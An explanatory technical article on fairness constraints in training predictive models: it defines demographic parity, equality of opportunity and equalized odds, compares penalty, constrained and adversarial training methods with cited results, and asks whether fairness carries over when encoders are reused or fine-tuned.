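# Fairness constraints in model training and whether they carry over to new tasks

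## Fairness criteria, tasks and where training can enforce them

A fairness constraint is a condition that developers add to a predictive model's training so that the model treats demographic groups alike in some measurable respect. A lender might want its model to approve men and women at the same rate, and a hospital might want a screening model to detect an illness as reliably in Black patients as in white ones. Oneto and Chiappa (2020) noted in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that most methods try to build a fair model from scratch for one specific task, although many real applications require using the same model, or part of it, for several. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still describes existing methods for learning fair representations as typically task-specific, requiring a separate model for each new use.

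### Tasks, groups and the parts of a model

A *task* is a population of cases together with the label that a model has to predict for them. Predicting which loan applicants in Texas will repay is one task. Predicting which applicants in Ohio will repay is another, and so is predicting which of the Texas applicants will move house within a year. Specialists in transfer learning, the reuse of what a model has learned, define the term more narrowly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (2019) calls the inputs and their distribution a "domain" and uses "task" only for the set of labels and the rule that connects inputs to them. The wider sense suits fairness better, because a change in either part can create a difference between groups. The *source task* is the one on which the developer applied the constraint, and the *target task* is the one on which somebody later uses the model.

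One data source can supply many tasks. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) builds prediction problems from a large US census survey with five labels: income above $50,000, public health insurance, an unchanged address since last year, employment, and a commute of more than 20 minutes. Each label has a separate dataset for each of five survey years in each of the fifty states and Puerto Rico, which makes 255 datasets per label and 1,275 tasks in total.

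Measuring any difference between groups requires a *group label*, the recorded sensitive attribute of each person, such as sex or race. Deleting that column from the data does not make a model fair. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, attribute this to redundant encodings, which are other features from which a model can work out the group. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, shows that enough features, each differing only slightly between two groups, can together identify the group with high accuracy.

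The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the positive label, and it often differs between groups. UCI Adult, a dataset that more than 300 fairness papers had used by 2021, labels whether a person earned over $50,000. Ding and colleagues traced the data to a 1994 survey and found that $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of income for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. The base rates were therefore roughly 24%, 12% and 11%. An ordinary model reaches 92.7% accuracy on women, against 85% overall, because about 89% of women fall below the threshold. Changing the income threshold changes the label and its base rates, and so creates a new task.

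Most of the models discussed here are neural networks, which can be divided into two parts. The *encoder* turns an input into a list of numbers, the *representation*, and the *head*, the final layer, predicts a label from that list. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) write the model as $f(x) = v^\top g_B(x)$, where $g_B$ is the encoder with weights $B$, $g_B(x)$ is the representation of $x$, and $v$ holds the weights of the head. A new label generally needs a new head, but the encoder, which usually took most of the data and computation to train, can be reused.

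### Three criteria and one example

Write $Y$ for the true label, $\hat Y$ for the model's prediction and $G$ for the group, with 1 as the positive value of both labels. *Demographic parity* holds when positive predictions are equally frequent in each group:

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid G=B)$$

The true label does not appear in it. *Equality of opportunity*, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, compares only people whose true label is positive:

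$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

Their motivating example is lending, where people who would repay a loan should have an equal chance of getting one. The rate in this formula is the true positive rate. *Equalized odds* adds the same equation for $Y=0$, so the groups must also have equal false positive rates. In their survey, Pessach and Shmueli (2020) write each criterion as an absolute difference between two groups that must stay below some small number. This difference is the *gap*, and a model with a gap of zero meets the criterion exactly.

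Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, 40 of whom are qualified. A model selects 50 applicants from each group, including 32 qualified applicants from group A and 24 from group B.

| Criterion | Rate that has to be equal | Uses the true label? | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selected, among all applicants | No | 50/100 = 0.50 | 50/100 = 0.50 | 0 |
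| Equality of opportunity | Selected, among the qualified | Yes | 32/40 = 0.80 | 24/40 = 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Equalized odds | Selected, among the qualified and among the unqualified | Yes | 0.80 and 18/60 = 0.30 | 0.60 and 26/60 = 0.43 | 0.20 and 0.13 |

The model therefore satisfies demographic parity, even though a qualified person has an 80% chance of selection in group A and only a 60% chance in group B. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity because it lets an employer choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the selection percentages match. This can happen unintentionally, since a model with little training data on group B will tend to pick badly there. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan add that the badly chosen recruits later perform worse, which leaves their group with a poor track record.

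A better model could satisfy both criteria in the example because the base rates are equal. If only 20 people in group B were qualified, a perfect model would select 40 people in A and 20 in B. It would meet equality of opportunity and equalized odds but have a demographic parity gap of 0.2. *Classification* contains a general proof that, with a yes-or-no label and unequal base rates, only a prediction unrelated to the true label can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds.

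That might seem to settle the choice in favour of the criteria that use the true label, but they are only as good as the label. Oneto and Chiappa go through the best-known dispute of this sort, over COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica reported a false positive rate of 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white ones, and false negative rates of 28.0% and 47.7%. These are equalized odds gaps of about 0.21 and 0.20. The company behind the tool answered that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, which holds when equal shares of each group's high scorers go on to reoffend. Oneto and Chiappa think both sides used the wrong test. Police concentrate on a small number of neighbourhoods, so the recorded outcomes may themselves carry unfairness, and a model that predicted them perfectly would pass both tests while reproducing it. (Predictive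 parity plays little part in what follows. Ordinary training often comes close to its broader form, equal meaning of a score in each group, without any constraint.)

Papers define these gaps differently, so their figures may not be directly comparable. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) adds the two equalized odds gaps together, which would give 0.33 for the applicants above. It also defines equal opportunity over people with the label 0, which gives the applicant model a gap of 0.13 instead of the 0.20 under the usual definition.

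### Before, during or after training

Developers can intervene at three points. *Pre-processing* changes the training data, for instance by changing some labels, giving some cases more weight, or transforming the features so that the groups look alike. As *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) points out, this requires access to the data but not necessarily to the model.

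*In-processing* enforces fairness during training, often by adding to the training loss a penalty that grows with the gap. The developer needs the raw data and control of the training run. The model can reach the best accuracy that the constraint allows, because training optimises for accuracy and fairness together.

*Post-processing* leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its outputs, typically by using a different selection threshold for each group. It can be used without access to the model's internals. A common objection is that it openly applies different standards to different groups.

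In-processing has attracted the most research. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collected 341 publications on tabular data, of which 212 used in-processing, 123 pre-processing and 56 post-processing, with 70 combining more than one. Working programmers also seem to prefer in-processing, though by a smaller margin. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) reports in-processing in 44.8% of the GitHub projects it covers and pre-processing in 37.9%.

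The boundary between pre-processing and in-processing is less clear when a model has an encoder. A team that trains an encoder under a fairness constraint is doing in-processing. If a second team receives only the resulting representations and trains its own classifier on them, its data has in effect been pre-processed. The second team may never learn which label or population the first team had in mind.

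### Three ways to reuse a model

The simplest reuse is to apply *the same classifier to a new population or a new label*, with no further training. For example, an employer might use a hiring model from one state in another, or a landlord might screen tenants with a score that a bank built to predict loan defaults. When Ding and colleagues trained models on one state and tested them on another, accuracy and fairness could move in either direction, and they called the results generally unpredictable. Testing across years did less harm than testing across states, and the fairness criteria were more stable over time than accuracy was.

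If only the label changes, the demographic parity gap stays the same because the population and the predictions do. The equality of opportunity gap can change because a different set of people now counts as positive. Suppose the employer in the example keeps its 100 selections and treats them as predictions of who will stay for two years. The demographic parity gap is still 0, but the equality of opportunity gap could in principle be anything from 0 to 1.

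Another option is *a frozen encoder with a new head*. The developer keeps the encoder's weights fixed and trains only a new final classifier on the representation, which is called linear probing when the classifier is linear. Madras and colleagues describe a commercial setting in which a data owner sells representations to vendors without knowing what they will predict. One vendor may care only about accuracy, and another may want to discriminate. The owner wants a representation from which neither can build an unfair classifier.

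The new head is usually trained without a fairness constraint, so any fairness in the final predictions has to come from the representation or from chance. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) tests this design by freezing a representation trained for fairness, discarding the original head and fitting a new one for predictive accuracy alone. Accuracy changed by at most 0.65 percentage points across five datasets, so the frozen representation had kept the information the new head needed for prediction. Separate measurements are needed to tell whether the representation also keeps the fairness gap small, especially when the new head predicts a different label.

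Most large models reach new tasks as *a fine-tuned or prompted model*. Fine-tuning continues training all or part of the model on data from the target task, so the encoder may change along with the head. Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022 that updating every weight can distort the encoder's representation. The new head starts out random and fits the data badly, so training adjusts the encoder while the head is still learning. These adjustments change the representation of inputs that resemble the new training data but leave that of other inputs largely as it was. Across ten datasets, full fine-tuning was more accurate than using a frozen encoder on familiar data (85% to 83%) but less accurate on unfamiliar data (59% to 66%). These figures do not directly measure differences between groups. But if ordinary fine-tuning can damage features that were useful for prediction, there is no obvious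 reason it would preserve a property like fairness, which is not part of the new training loss.

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights. The user describes the task in the input, and the model answers using what it learned in earlier training. The usual worry here is *bias transfer*, in which biases pass from a pre-trained model to the models people derive from it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites evidence that reducing bias in the original model also reduces what passes on, and recommends more work on this. The same model could lose some of its fairness in fine-tuning and keep some of it.

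### Is the model still fair, and how would one know?

Measuring the gap on the target task shows whether a model reused in one of these ways is fair there. Testing whether the earlier constraint carried over also requires a second model, trained and reused in the same way but without the constraint on the source task. If the constrained model has a gap of 0.12 on the target task and the unconstrained one has 0.20, the constraint carried over in part, but the model may still be too unfair to deploy. If both have a gap of 0.03, the model does well by this criterion, but the constraint made no difference to the gap.

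Fairness can be hard to measure on the target population. Demographic parity needs only predictions and group labels from that population, so a developer can check it on the first day, but the other two criteria also need true labels. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) treats as standard the case where a developer has labelled data from the source and, at best, unlabelled data from the target, because target labels are often expensive or slow to arrive. A lender, for example, waits years to see who repays. It never learns whether most of the people it turned down would have repaid, even though the criterion is supposed to count the opportunities those people missed.

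Sample size is another problem, because equality of opportunity uses only the positive cases, which may be few. Ding and colleagues found that at high income thresholds the confidence intervals became too wide to compare methods meaningfully. In the applicant example, with 40 qualified people in each group, the gap of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.10, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.4. Narrowing that to plus or minus 0.05 would take about 640 qualified applicants in each group.

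## Writing a fairness criterion into the loss

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights in small steps that lower a *loss*, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the true labels. A fairness penalty enters as a second term:

$$\min_h \; L(h) + \lambda R(h)$$

$h(x)$ is the model's score for person $x$, between 0 and 1, $L$ is the ordinary loss, $R$ is the penalty, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. The developer has to choose a criterion, put it in a form that can be used in training, decide between a penalty and a fixed limit, set the weight, and check the result on data not used in training. Each step uses information from the source task.

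The choice of criterion depends partly on how far the developer trusts the labels. *Metrizing Fairness* (Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn, 2022) gives an example with two equal-sized groups. In each group, half of the people have a 70% chance of succeeding and the other half have a 30% chance. The recorded labels are accurate for one group but give everyone in the other a 40% chance. A model that fits these labels as well as possible never selects anyone from the second group. Imposing demographic parity raises its error on the recorded labels from 35% to 40%, but lowers its error on the true outcomes from 40% to 30%. A developer with only the recorded labels would see only the increase. The benefit depends on the groups really being alike, which the developer cannot check from the recorded data.

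### Replacing the gap with a smooth quantity

A gap counts yes-or-no decisions, and a decision changes only when a score crosses the threshold. Most small changes to a network's weights move no score across it, so the gap stays the same and training gets no indication of which way to adjust the weights. Developers therefore use a stand-in that they can compute from the scores. The simplest one for demographic parity is the difference in mean scores:

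$$R_{DP}(h)=\left|\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i\in A}h(x_i)-\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i\in B}h(x_i)\right|$$

For equality of opportunity, the sums run only over people whose label is positive, of whom there are $n_{A,1}$ and $n_{B,1}$:

$$R_{EO}(h)=\left|\frac{1}{n_{A,1}}\sum_{i\in A,\,y_i=1}h(x_i)-\frac{1}{n_{B,1}}\sum_{i\in B,\,y_i=1}h(x_i)\right|$$

Equalized odds needs a second term of this kind for people whose label is negative. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses a published equalized odds penalty that divides by the size of the whole group rather than by the number of positives or negatives in it, so its value depends on base rates as well as error rates. Suppose a model finds 80% of the positives in both groups, and the base rates are 40% in group A and 20% in group B. The model misses 8% of everyone in group A and 4% of everyone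 in group B, so the penalty measures a difference of 0.04 even though the true positive rates are equal.

Even with the right denominators, equal mean scores do not guarantee equal decisions. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. Everyone in group A scores 0.55, while half of group B scores 0.95 and the other half 0.15. Both means are 0.55, so the penalty is zero, but the model selects all of group A and only half of group B. *FAIRRET* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2024) describes a partial remedy in which the scores pass through a steeper S-shaped curve that pushes them towards 0 or 1. This approximates yes-or-no decisions better but provides weaker gradients for training.

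Their own software package, also called fairret, divides each group's mean score $\bar h_g$ by the overall mean $\bar h$ and penalises the deviation from 1:

$$v_g=\left|\frac{\bar h_g}{\bar h}-1\right|$$

Without this division, a model could shrink the penalty by lowering everyone's scores. Halving mean scores of 0.4 and 0.2 also halves the difference between them, but leaves the ratios unchanged.

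Two older methods also work with averages. Zafar and colleagues limit the covariance between group membership and the signed distance $d(x)$ from the decision boundary of a linear classifier. With $z_i=1$ for members of group A and 0 for members of group B, the constraint is:

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(z_i-\bar z)\,d(x_i)\right|\le c$$

For two groups, this covariance equals the difference between the groups' mean distances multiplied by both groups' shares of the data. The same limit is therefore stricter when the groups are closer in size. With $c=0.01$, the mean distances can differ by 0.04 if the groups are equally large, and by 0.11 if one group makes up 90% of the data.

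Kamishima and colleagues' *prejudice remover* (2012) penalises the mutual information between prediction and group, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. Averaged over the training cases, it is:

$$R_{PR}(h)=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\left[\bar h_g\ln\frac{\bar h_g}{\bar h}+(1-\bar h_g)\ln\frac{1-\bar h_g}{1-\bar h}\right]$$

This is zero when the mean scores are equal, and about 0.02 for two groups of equal size with mean scores of 0.6 and 0.4. It would also miss the difference between groups A and B in the threshold example.

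MinDiff compares whole distributions of scores instead of their means. Prost and colleagues published it in 2019, and it is the main in-processing method in the Responsible AI toolkit of TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. As Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, set it out, the penalty is the *maximum mean discrepancy* between the scores of the two groups' positive cases. Let $U$ and $U'$ be the scores of two random positives from group A, $V$ and $V'$ those of two from group B, and $k$ a function that is large when two scores are similar. Then:

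$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=E[k(U,U')]+E[k(V,V')]-2E[k(U,V)]$$

The result is zero when scores are as similar across the groups as they are within them. With a suitable $k$, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, in which case any threshold gives both groups the same true positive rate.

A further option is to compare prediction losses. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, compute the average loss $L^{y,g}$ for each combination of label and group and penalise its distance from the average $L^{y}$ for everyone with that label:

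$$L+\lambda\sum_{y}\sum_{g}\left|L^{y,g}-L^{y}\right|$$

For positive cases, the average loss is the average of $-\ln h(x)$, which the paper treats as an approximation to minus the logarithm of the true positive rate, so equal losses mean roughly equal true positive rates. With two groups, the penalty in effect gives more weight, within each label, to the group the model currently predicts worse, and less to the other.

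All of these terms depend on the source task, but in different ways. The table also includes the reductions approach, which enforces a fixed limit.

| Method | Source labels in the fairness term | Source population | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean scores | None | Mean score of each group | Not used |
| The same, positives only | Who counts as positive | Mean score of each group's positives | Not used |
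| Covariance constraint | None | Mean distances and group shares | Not used |
| Prejudice remover | None | Mean scores and group shares | Not used |
| MinDiff | Who counts as positive | Score distribution of each group's positives | Irrelevant if the match is exact |
| Class-wise loss difference | All labels | Average loss for each label and group | Not used |
| Reductions | Depends on the criterion | Selection or error rates of each group | Built in |

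Most of the penalties don't depend on the threshold, so changing it after training can create a gap in decisions even if the scores stay the same. The penalty in the last row equalises decisions only at the threshold the developer used in training.

### A penalty or a fixed limit

With a penalty, the final gap depends on the balance between fairness and accuracy. With a hard constraint, the practitioner sets the largest acceptable gap in advance and seeks the most accurate model within it. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2026) repeat an argument by Cotter and colleagues that constraints are preferable because a practitioner can state a limit directly, whereas the right penalty weight may differ from one dataset to the next.

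Agarwal and colleagues' *reductions approach* (2018) enforces such limits on the decisions themselves, without a smooth stand-in. It treats training as a game between a learner, who chooses a classifier, and an opponent, who sets a price for violating each constraint. The prices are *Lagrange multipliers* $\lambda_k$:

$$\min_{Q}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0,\;\sum_k\lambda_k\le B}\;\mathrm{err}(Q)+\sum_k\lambda_k\left(\mathrm{gap}_k(Q)-\varepsilon_k\right)$$

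$Q$ is a random mixture of classifiers, $\mathrm{err}(Q)$ is its error rate, $\varepsilon_k$ is the limit on the gap in constraint $k$, and $B$ is the upper limit on the Lagrange multipliers. Each gap can be positive or negative, so a pair of constraints limits it in both directions.

Each round starts with fixed additional penalties for selecting or rejecting members of each group, and the learner trains an ordinary classifier on data weighted by those penalties. The opponent then adjusts the penalties to put more weight on the constraints that the new classifier violates. If the classifier selected too few people from group B, the penalty for rejecting them rises in the next round. For demographic parity, the penalties apply to everyone in the group, and for equality of opportunity, only to people whose recorded label is positive. After many rounds, the developer keeps a mixture of all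 the classifiers and picks one at random for each decision. The penalties reflect the source population, and nobody updates them when the mixture is used elsewhere.

Training a new classifier in every round is practical for small models but takes a lot of computation for large networks. Versions for neural networks instead adjust the multipliers during a single training run. After each batch of data, they raise a multiplier in proportion to the measured violation and then update the weights once. Kliachkin and colleagues point out that no existing algorithm of this type has been proven to reach a solution for neural networks in general.

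### Setting the penalty weight

Kliachkin and colleagues tried a range of penalty weights on US census data, with income above $50,000 as the label. For Oklahoma, they compared white and non-white people, using a fairret penalty on the difference in accuracy. For Virginia, they compared five marital-status groups, using a penalty on differences in loss. In both cases they measured how far the groups' losses exceeded a set limit on validation data, which is held back for choosing settings.

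| Setting | Penalty weight | Prediction loss | Violation of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma, race | 0 | 0.406 | 0.020 |
| | 1 | 0.406 | 0.010 |
| | 2 | 0.421 | 0.012 |
| | 3 | 0.539 | 0.004 |
| | 4 | 0.676 | 0.001 |
| Virginia, marital status | 0 | 0.432 | 0.075 |
| | 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.030 |
| | 0.4 | 0.512 | 0.001 |
| | 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.000 |

The untrained Oklahoma network had a loss of about 0.7, so with a weight of 4 it had learned almost nothing. It met the limit because a model that gives everyone nearly the same score treats the groups nearly alike. The team chose a weight of 3 for Oklahoma and 0.4 for Virginia, and neither would be much use for the other. The best constrained method in Virginia needed less tuning. It kept violations at or below 0.001 under all four settings the team tried, with losses between 0.530 and 0.542. The penalty did slightly better at its best weight,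 but the team had to search for that weight.

The effect of a given weight also depends on the population. Finocchiaro (2024), in *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers*, derives the best decisions for two applicants from different groups when the objective is $(1-\lambda)$ times the error plus $\lambda$ times the demographic parity gap. Suppose their chances of repaying a loan are 90% and 30%. Without a penalty, the lender approves only the first applicant. A weight of 0.1 doesn't change this, but a weight of 0.2 leads the lender to approve both. If the first applicant's chance is instead 60%, the same weight of 0.2 leads the lender to refuse both.

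There is no standard way to pick the final model. Shen and colleagues find a method's best accuracy on development data, then choose settings that reduce the gap while staying as close to that accuracy as possible. Veldanda and colleagues cap the gap at 10 percentage points, adjust the thresholds for each group after training to meet that cap, and compare the remaining errors. The second rule suits a developer who already knows how large a gap is acceptable.

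### Fair in training, unfair on new cases

A network with enough weights can memorise its training data. It then makes no errors on that data in any group, so the gaps in error rates are zero and penalising them has no further effect. Veldanda and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with MinDiff on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The label was blond hair and the groups were men and women. Only 15% of the people were blond, and only 6% of those were men, so ordinary models missed a far larger share of blond men than of blond women.

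Networks of width 11 or more could fit the training data perfectly. At width 5, MinDiff with a weight of 1.5 reduced the gap between groups in the share of blond people missed on test data from 48.8 to 37.1 percentage points. At width 64, it reduced the gap only from 42.5 to 41.6. During training, an over-parameterized network (one large enough to memorise the data) reached zero loss after about 20,000 steps, and its training gap fell to zero at the same point, which left the penalty nothing to reduce. A demographic parity penalty would continue to act, because a model that reproduces every training label also reproduces the difference in base rates between groups.

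The remedy is to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Early stopping ends training when the prediction loss on validation data starts to rise. *Flooding* replaces the loss $L$ with $|L-b|+b$, which pushes the loss back up whenever it falls below a chosen level $b$. At width 64, with the gap held to 10 points, MinDiff alone had an error of 6.07%, worse than the 5.76% without any penalty. The error fell to 4.70% with early stopping and to 4.67% with flooding. On a second dataset of birds photographed against land or water, flooding helped only a little, while early stopping or weight decay, which keeps the weights small, worked better. A developer therefore has to test several of these techniques alongside the penalty.

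Cherepanova and colleagues reported similar trouble in 2021 with networks that detect five conditions in chest X-rays. They measured the difference between men and women in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Without a penalty, the average difference was 0.002 on training data and 0.047 on test data. With an equalized odds penalty, the training difference was still 0.002, but the test difference was 0.087. Computing the penalty on held-out data did not help either, and all three penalties tried this way gave test differences above 0.05. A penalty on the difference in losses reduced the test difference to 0.028, but it widened the differences between age groups for one of the conditions.

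These test figures come from only 234 images, so chance may have affected them a lot. On a validation set of about 45,000 images, the average differences were between 0.005 and 0.011 with or without a penalty. The larger sample gives little evidence that the penalties did serious harm, but it also shows no clear benefit, perhaps partly because none of the penalties targeted AUC directly.

Their face recognition experiment gives clearer evidence of a correction that did not carry over to new people. They changed the training loss so that the network had to separate women's faces from one another by a wider margin. On new photographs of people from the training set, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points. On photographs of people outside the training set, the gap grew from 4.2 to 8.1 points, and accuracy for women dropped from 90.7% to 85.7%. A developer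 who validated only on people from the training set would have chosen the model that did worse on new people.

Another problem is that small batches inflate the penalty. Each training step estimates the penalty from one batch, and the absolute difference between two noisy averages is above zero even when there is no gap. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, a perfectly fair model will show an average difference of about 0.12 in batches with eight people from each group, and about 0.015 with 512 from each. Buyl and colleagues found that small batches overstated their penalty and that the estimate came close to its full-data value only at about 1,024 cases per batch, and they used 4,096. Rychener and colleagues prove that squared versions of some distances, including the maximum mean discrepancy, allow estimates that are correct on average even in small batches.

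Rare groups make a fairness penalty computed on each batch noisier. Blond men are about 0.9% of CelebA, so a random batch of 128 contains about one of them, and roughly three batches in ten contain none. Smaller batches can still help, because the noise makes memorising harder. But when Veldanda and colleagues reduced the batch size from 128 to 32 and 8, the results improved only for networks close to the size at which memorising becomes possible.

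### How the methods compare

*FFB* (Fair Fairness Benchmark; Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest comparison, with 45,079 training runs. It covers mean-score penalties, the prejudice remover, adversarial methods and HSIC. HSIC penalizes statistical dependence between scores and group and, like MinDiff, compares more than averages. It gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness overall, though it did less well on images. A larger penalty weight generally produced a smaller gap for every method except adversarial debiasing, which trains the model against a second network that tries to predict the group. On tabular and image data, fairness varied more than accuracy during training, so the result depended on when training stopped. Results were more stable when training continued until the step size had become very small.

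Han and colleagues also found that some popular datasets have little unfairness to remove. An ordinary model's demographic parity gap between men and women was 16.7 percentage points on UCI Adult, but 0.6 points on the census task of predicting employment.

In 2024, fairret outperformed the benchmark's versions of HSIC, the prejudice remover and adversarial debiasing on four tabular datasets. Buyl and colleagues got the best results with a penalty that measures the distance from the model's current scores to the nearest set of fair scores. These results held for demographic parity and equality of opportunity, but every method did poorly on predictive parity, where part of the improvement in training disappeared on test data.

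In 2026, Kliachkin and colleagues compared constrained training with a fairret penalty, using the Oklahoma data. They trained a small network on about 14,000 cases. All the constrained methods limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people to 0.005. The table gives test results averaged over ten runs. The two fairness columns show how far groups are from the average, so lower is better.

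| Training method | Demographic parity measure | Equalized odds measure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.098 | 0.155 | 20.9% |
| fairret penalty | 0.091 | 0.141 | 21.1% |
| Switching subgradient | 0.103 | 0.168 | 21.2% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.086 | 0.123 | 23.9% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.058 | 0.114 | 24.4% |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.083 | 0.108 | 22.3% |

The two Lagrangian methods, which adjust multipliers during training, reduced the equalized odds measure by about a quarter or more. The smoothed version lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. The unsmoothed version had the best demographic parity, but its measure of predictive parity rose from 0.061 to 0.221. The fairness gains carried over to test data better than those in the large image networks. The smoothed method's equalized odds measure was 0.091 in training and 0.108 on test data.

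The switching subgradient method shows how a stand-in for a fairness gap can shrink while the gap itself does not. At each step, the method improves accuracy if the model meets the constraint and otherwise reduces the violation. Its average violation on validation data was 0.003, compared with 0.020 for ordinary training, yet neither fairness measure in the table improved. Kliachkin and colleagues suggest that their settings favoured accuracy over the constraint, but their tuning results suggest the opposite, because the method had a low violation and a high prediction loss of 0.567. Its scores were bunched near the middle of the range. There, the groups can have almost equal losses even though small differences in score still put people on opposite sides of the threshold.

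Penalties that target the criterion more closely can do much better, at least when the training data contain an association that the test data lack. Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to label tweets as happy or sad, with 80% of the happy training tweets in African American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English. The test data had no such imbalance. Their loss-difference penalty reduced the true positive rate gap from 40.2 to 10.8 percentage points and raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 72.1 to 75.0. Reweighting the training data instead reduced the gap to 14.7 points. On a second task, predicting 28 occupations from short biographies, the penalty reduced the gap only from 16.7 to 12.8 points. Reweighting reduced it to 8.6 points but lowered accuracy much more than the penalty did.

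In both experiments, Shen and colleagues kept the text encoder frozen, so the penalty changed only the layers they trained on top of it. Anyone who fitted a new head to the same encoder for another label would start from the original representation, without the correction.

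## Adversarial training against a predictor of group membership

Adversarial training adds a second network, the *adversary*, which guesses each person's group from something the main model produces. The developer trains the main model to predict the label while making the adversary's guesses fail. If the adversary works from the encoder's representation, training can change what the encoder passes to every later head, which a penalty on the top layers cannot do.

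### The training loop

Call the encoder $e$, the head $c$ and the adversary $a$. Each training step starts with a batch of people whose true labels $y$ and group labels $G$ are known. The head predicts the label from the encoder's representation, and the adversary guesses the group from it. One update then lowers the adversary's loss with the main model held fixed. Another changes the encoder and head so that the prediction loss falls and the adversary's loss rises. Over many batches, this approximates the objective:

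$$\min_{e,\,c}\;\max_{a}\;\; L\big(c(e(x)),\,y\big)-\lambda\,L_{adv}\big(a(e(x)),\,G\big)$$

$L_{adv}$ is the adversary's loss, and $L$ and $\lambda$ mean the same as for an ordinary penalty. Some developers combine the two updates into one. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, place a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary. The layer leaves the representation unchanged in the forward pass but multiplies the adversary's gradient by $-\lambda$ in the backward pass, so the update that lowers $L_{adv}$ for the adversary pushes the encoder to raise it.

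### Output or representation

The adversary of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, sees only the model's score. Their training rule moves the main model's weights $W$ against this direction:

$$\nabla_W L-\mathrm{proj}_{\nabla_W L_{adv}}\nabla_W L-\alpha\,\nabla_W L_{adv}$$

The last term, weighted by $\alpha$, raises the adversary's loss. The middle term removes the part of the prediction update that lies along the adversary's gradient. Without this term, a step that improves the predictions could also help the adversary.

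"Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning" (Zhang et al., 2018) tests the method on the UCI Adult dataset, aiming for equalized odds between men and women. The gap in false positive rates fell from 6.7 to 0.5 percentage points and the gap in false negative rates from 8.3 to 1.1, while accuracy dropped from 86.0% to 84.5%. High-earning women barely benefited, since the model still missed 44.6% of them, compared with 44.9% before. The false negative gap narrowed mainly because the share of high-earning men the model missed rose from 36.7% to 43.5%.

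Madras and colleagues point out that an adversary that sees only the model's output adds little to an ordinary fairness penalty. The best possible adversary's success equals the fairness gap, so training against it amounts to adding the gap to the loss. The encoder can still store group membership as long as the head used in training doesn't rely on it.

LAFTR (Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations) gives the adversary the whole representation. It can also train a *decoder*, which rebuilds the original input from the representation and the group label. Without the decoder, the adversary tends to strip out everything that doesn't help with the source label, some of which a later user might need. In the LAFTR experiments, the encoder also received the group label, so anyone reusing the encoder would need that label for each new person.

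Madras and colleagues compared the two designs on insurance and medical records, with patients split into two groups at age 70. After training, they fitted a new network to guess the age group from each representation. Always guessing the larger group would be right about 74% of the time.

| Training method | New network's accuracy in guessing the age group |
|---|---|
| No fairness term | 78.7% |
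| Fairness penalty | 78.4% |
| Adversary sees the output | 78.6% or 78.7%, depending on the decoder |
| Adversary sees the representation (LAFTR) | 76.1% |

The output-only adversary had no visible effect on what the encoder stored about group membership. LAFTR removed a little more than half of the advantage that a predictor of group membership had over always guessing the larger group, so membership was still partly predictable.

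### Matching the adversary to the criterion

LAFTR measures the adversary's success separately in each group, so that a large group cannot dominate:

$$S_{DP}(a)=P(a=A\mid G=A)+P(a=B\mid G=B)-1$$

This is 0 for an adversary that gives everyone the same answer and 1 for one that is always right. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, and the same quantity is computed among people with each label and added up:

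$$S_{EO}(a)=\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}\Big[P(a=A\mid G=A,Y=y)+P(a=B\mid G=B,Y=y)-1\Big]$$

Equality of opportunity keeps only one of the two terms, normally the one for $Y=1$.

| Criterion | Output-only adversary receives | LAFTR adversary receives | Source labels the adversary needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Score | Representation | None |
| Equalized odds | Score and true label | Representation and true label | All |
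| Equality of opportunity | Score, for positive cases only | Representation and true label, scored on positive cases only | Who counts as positive |

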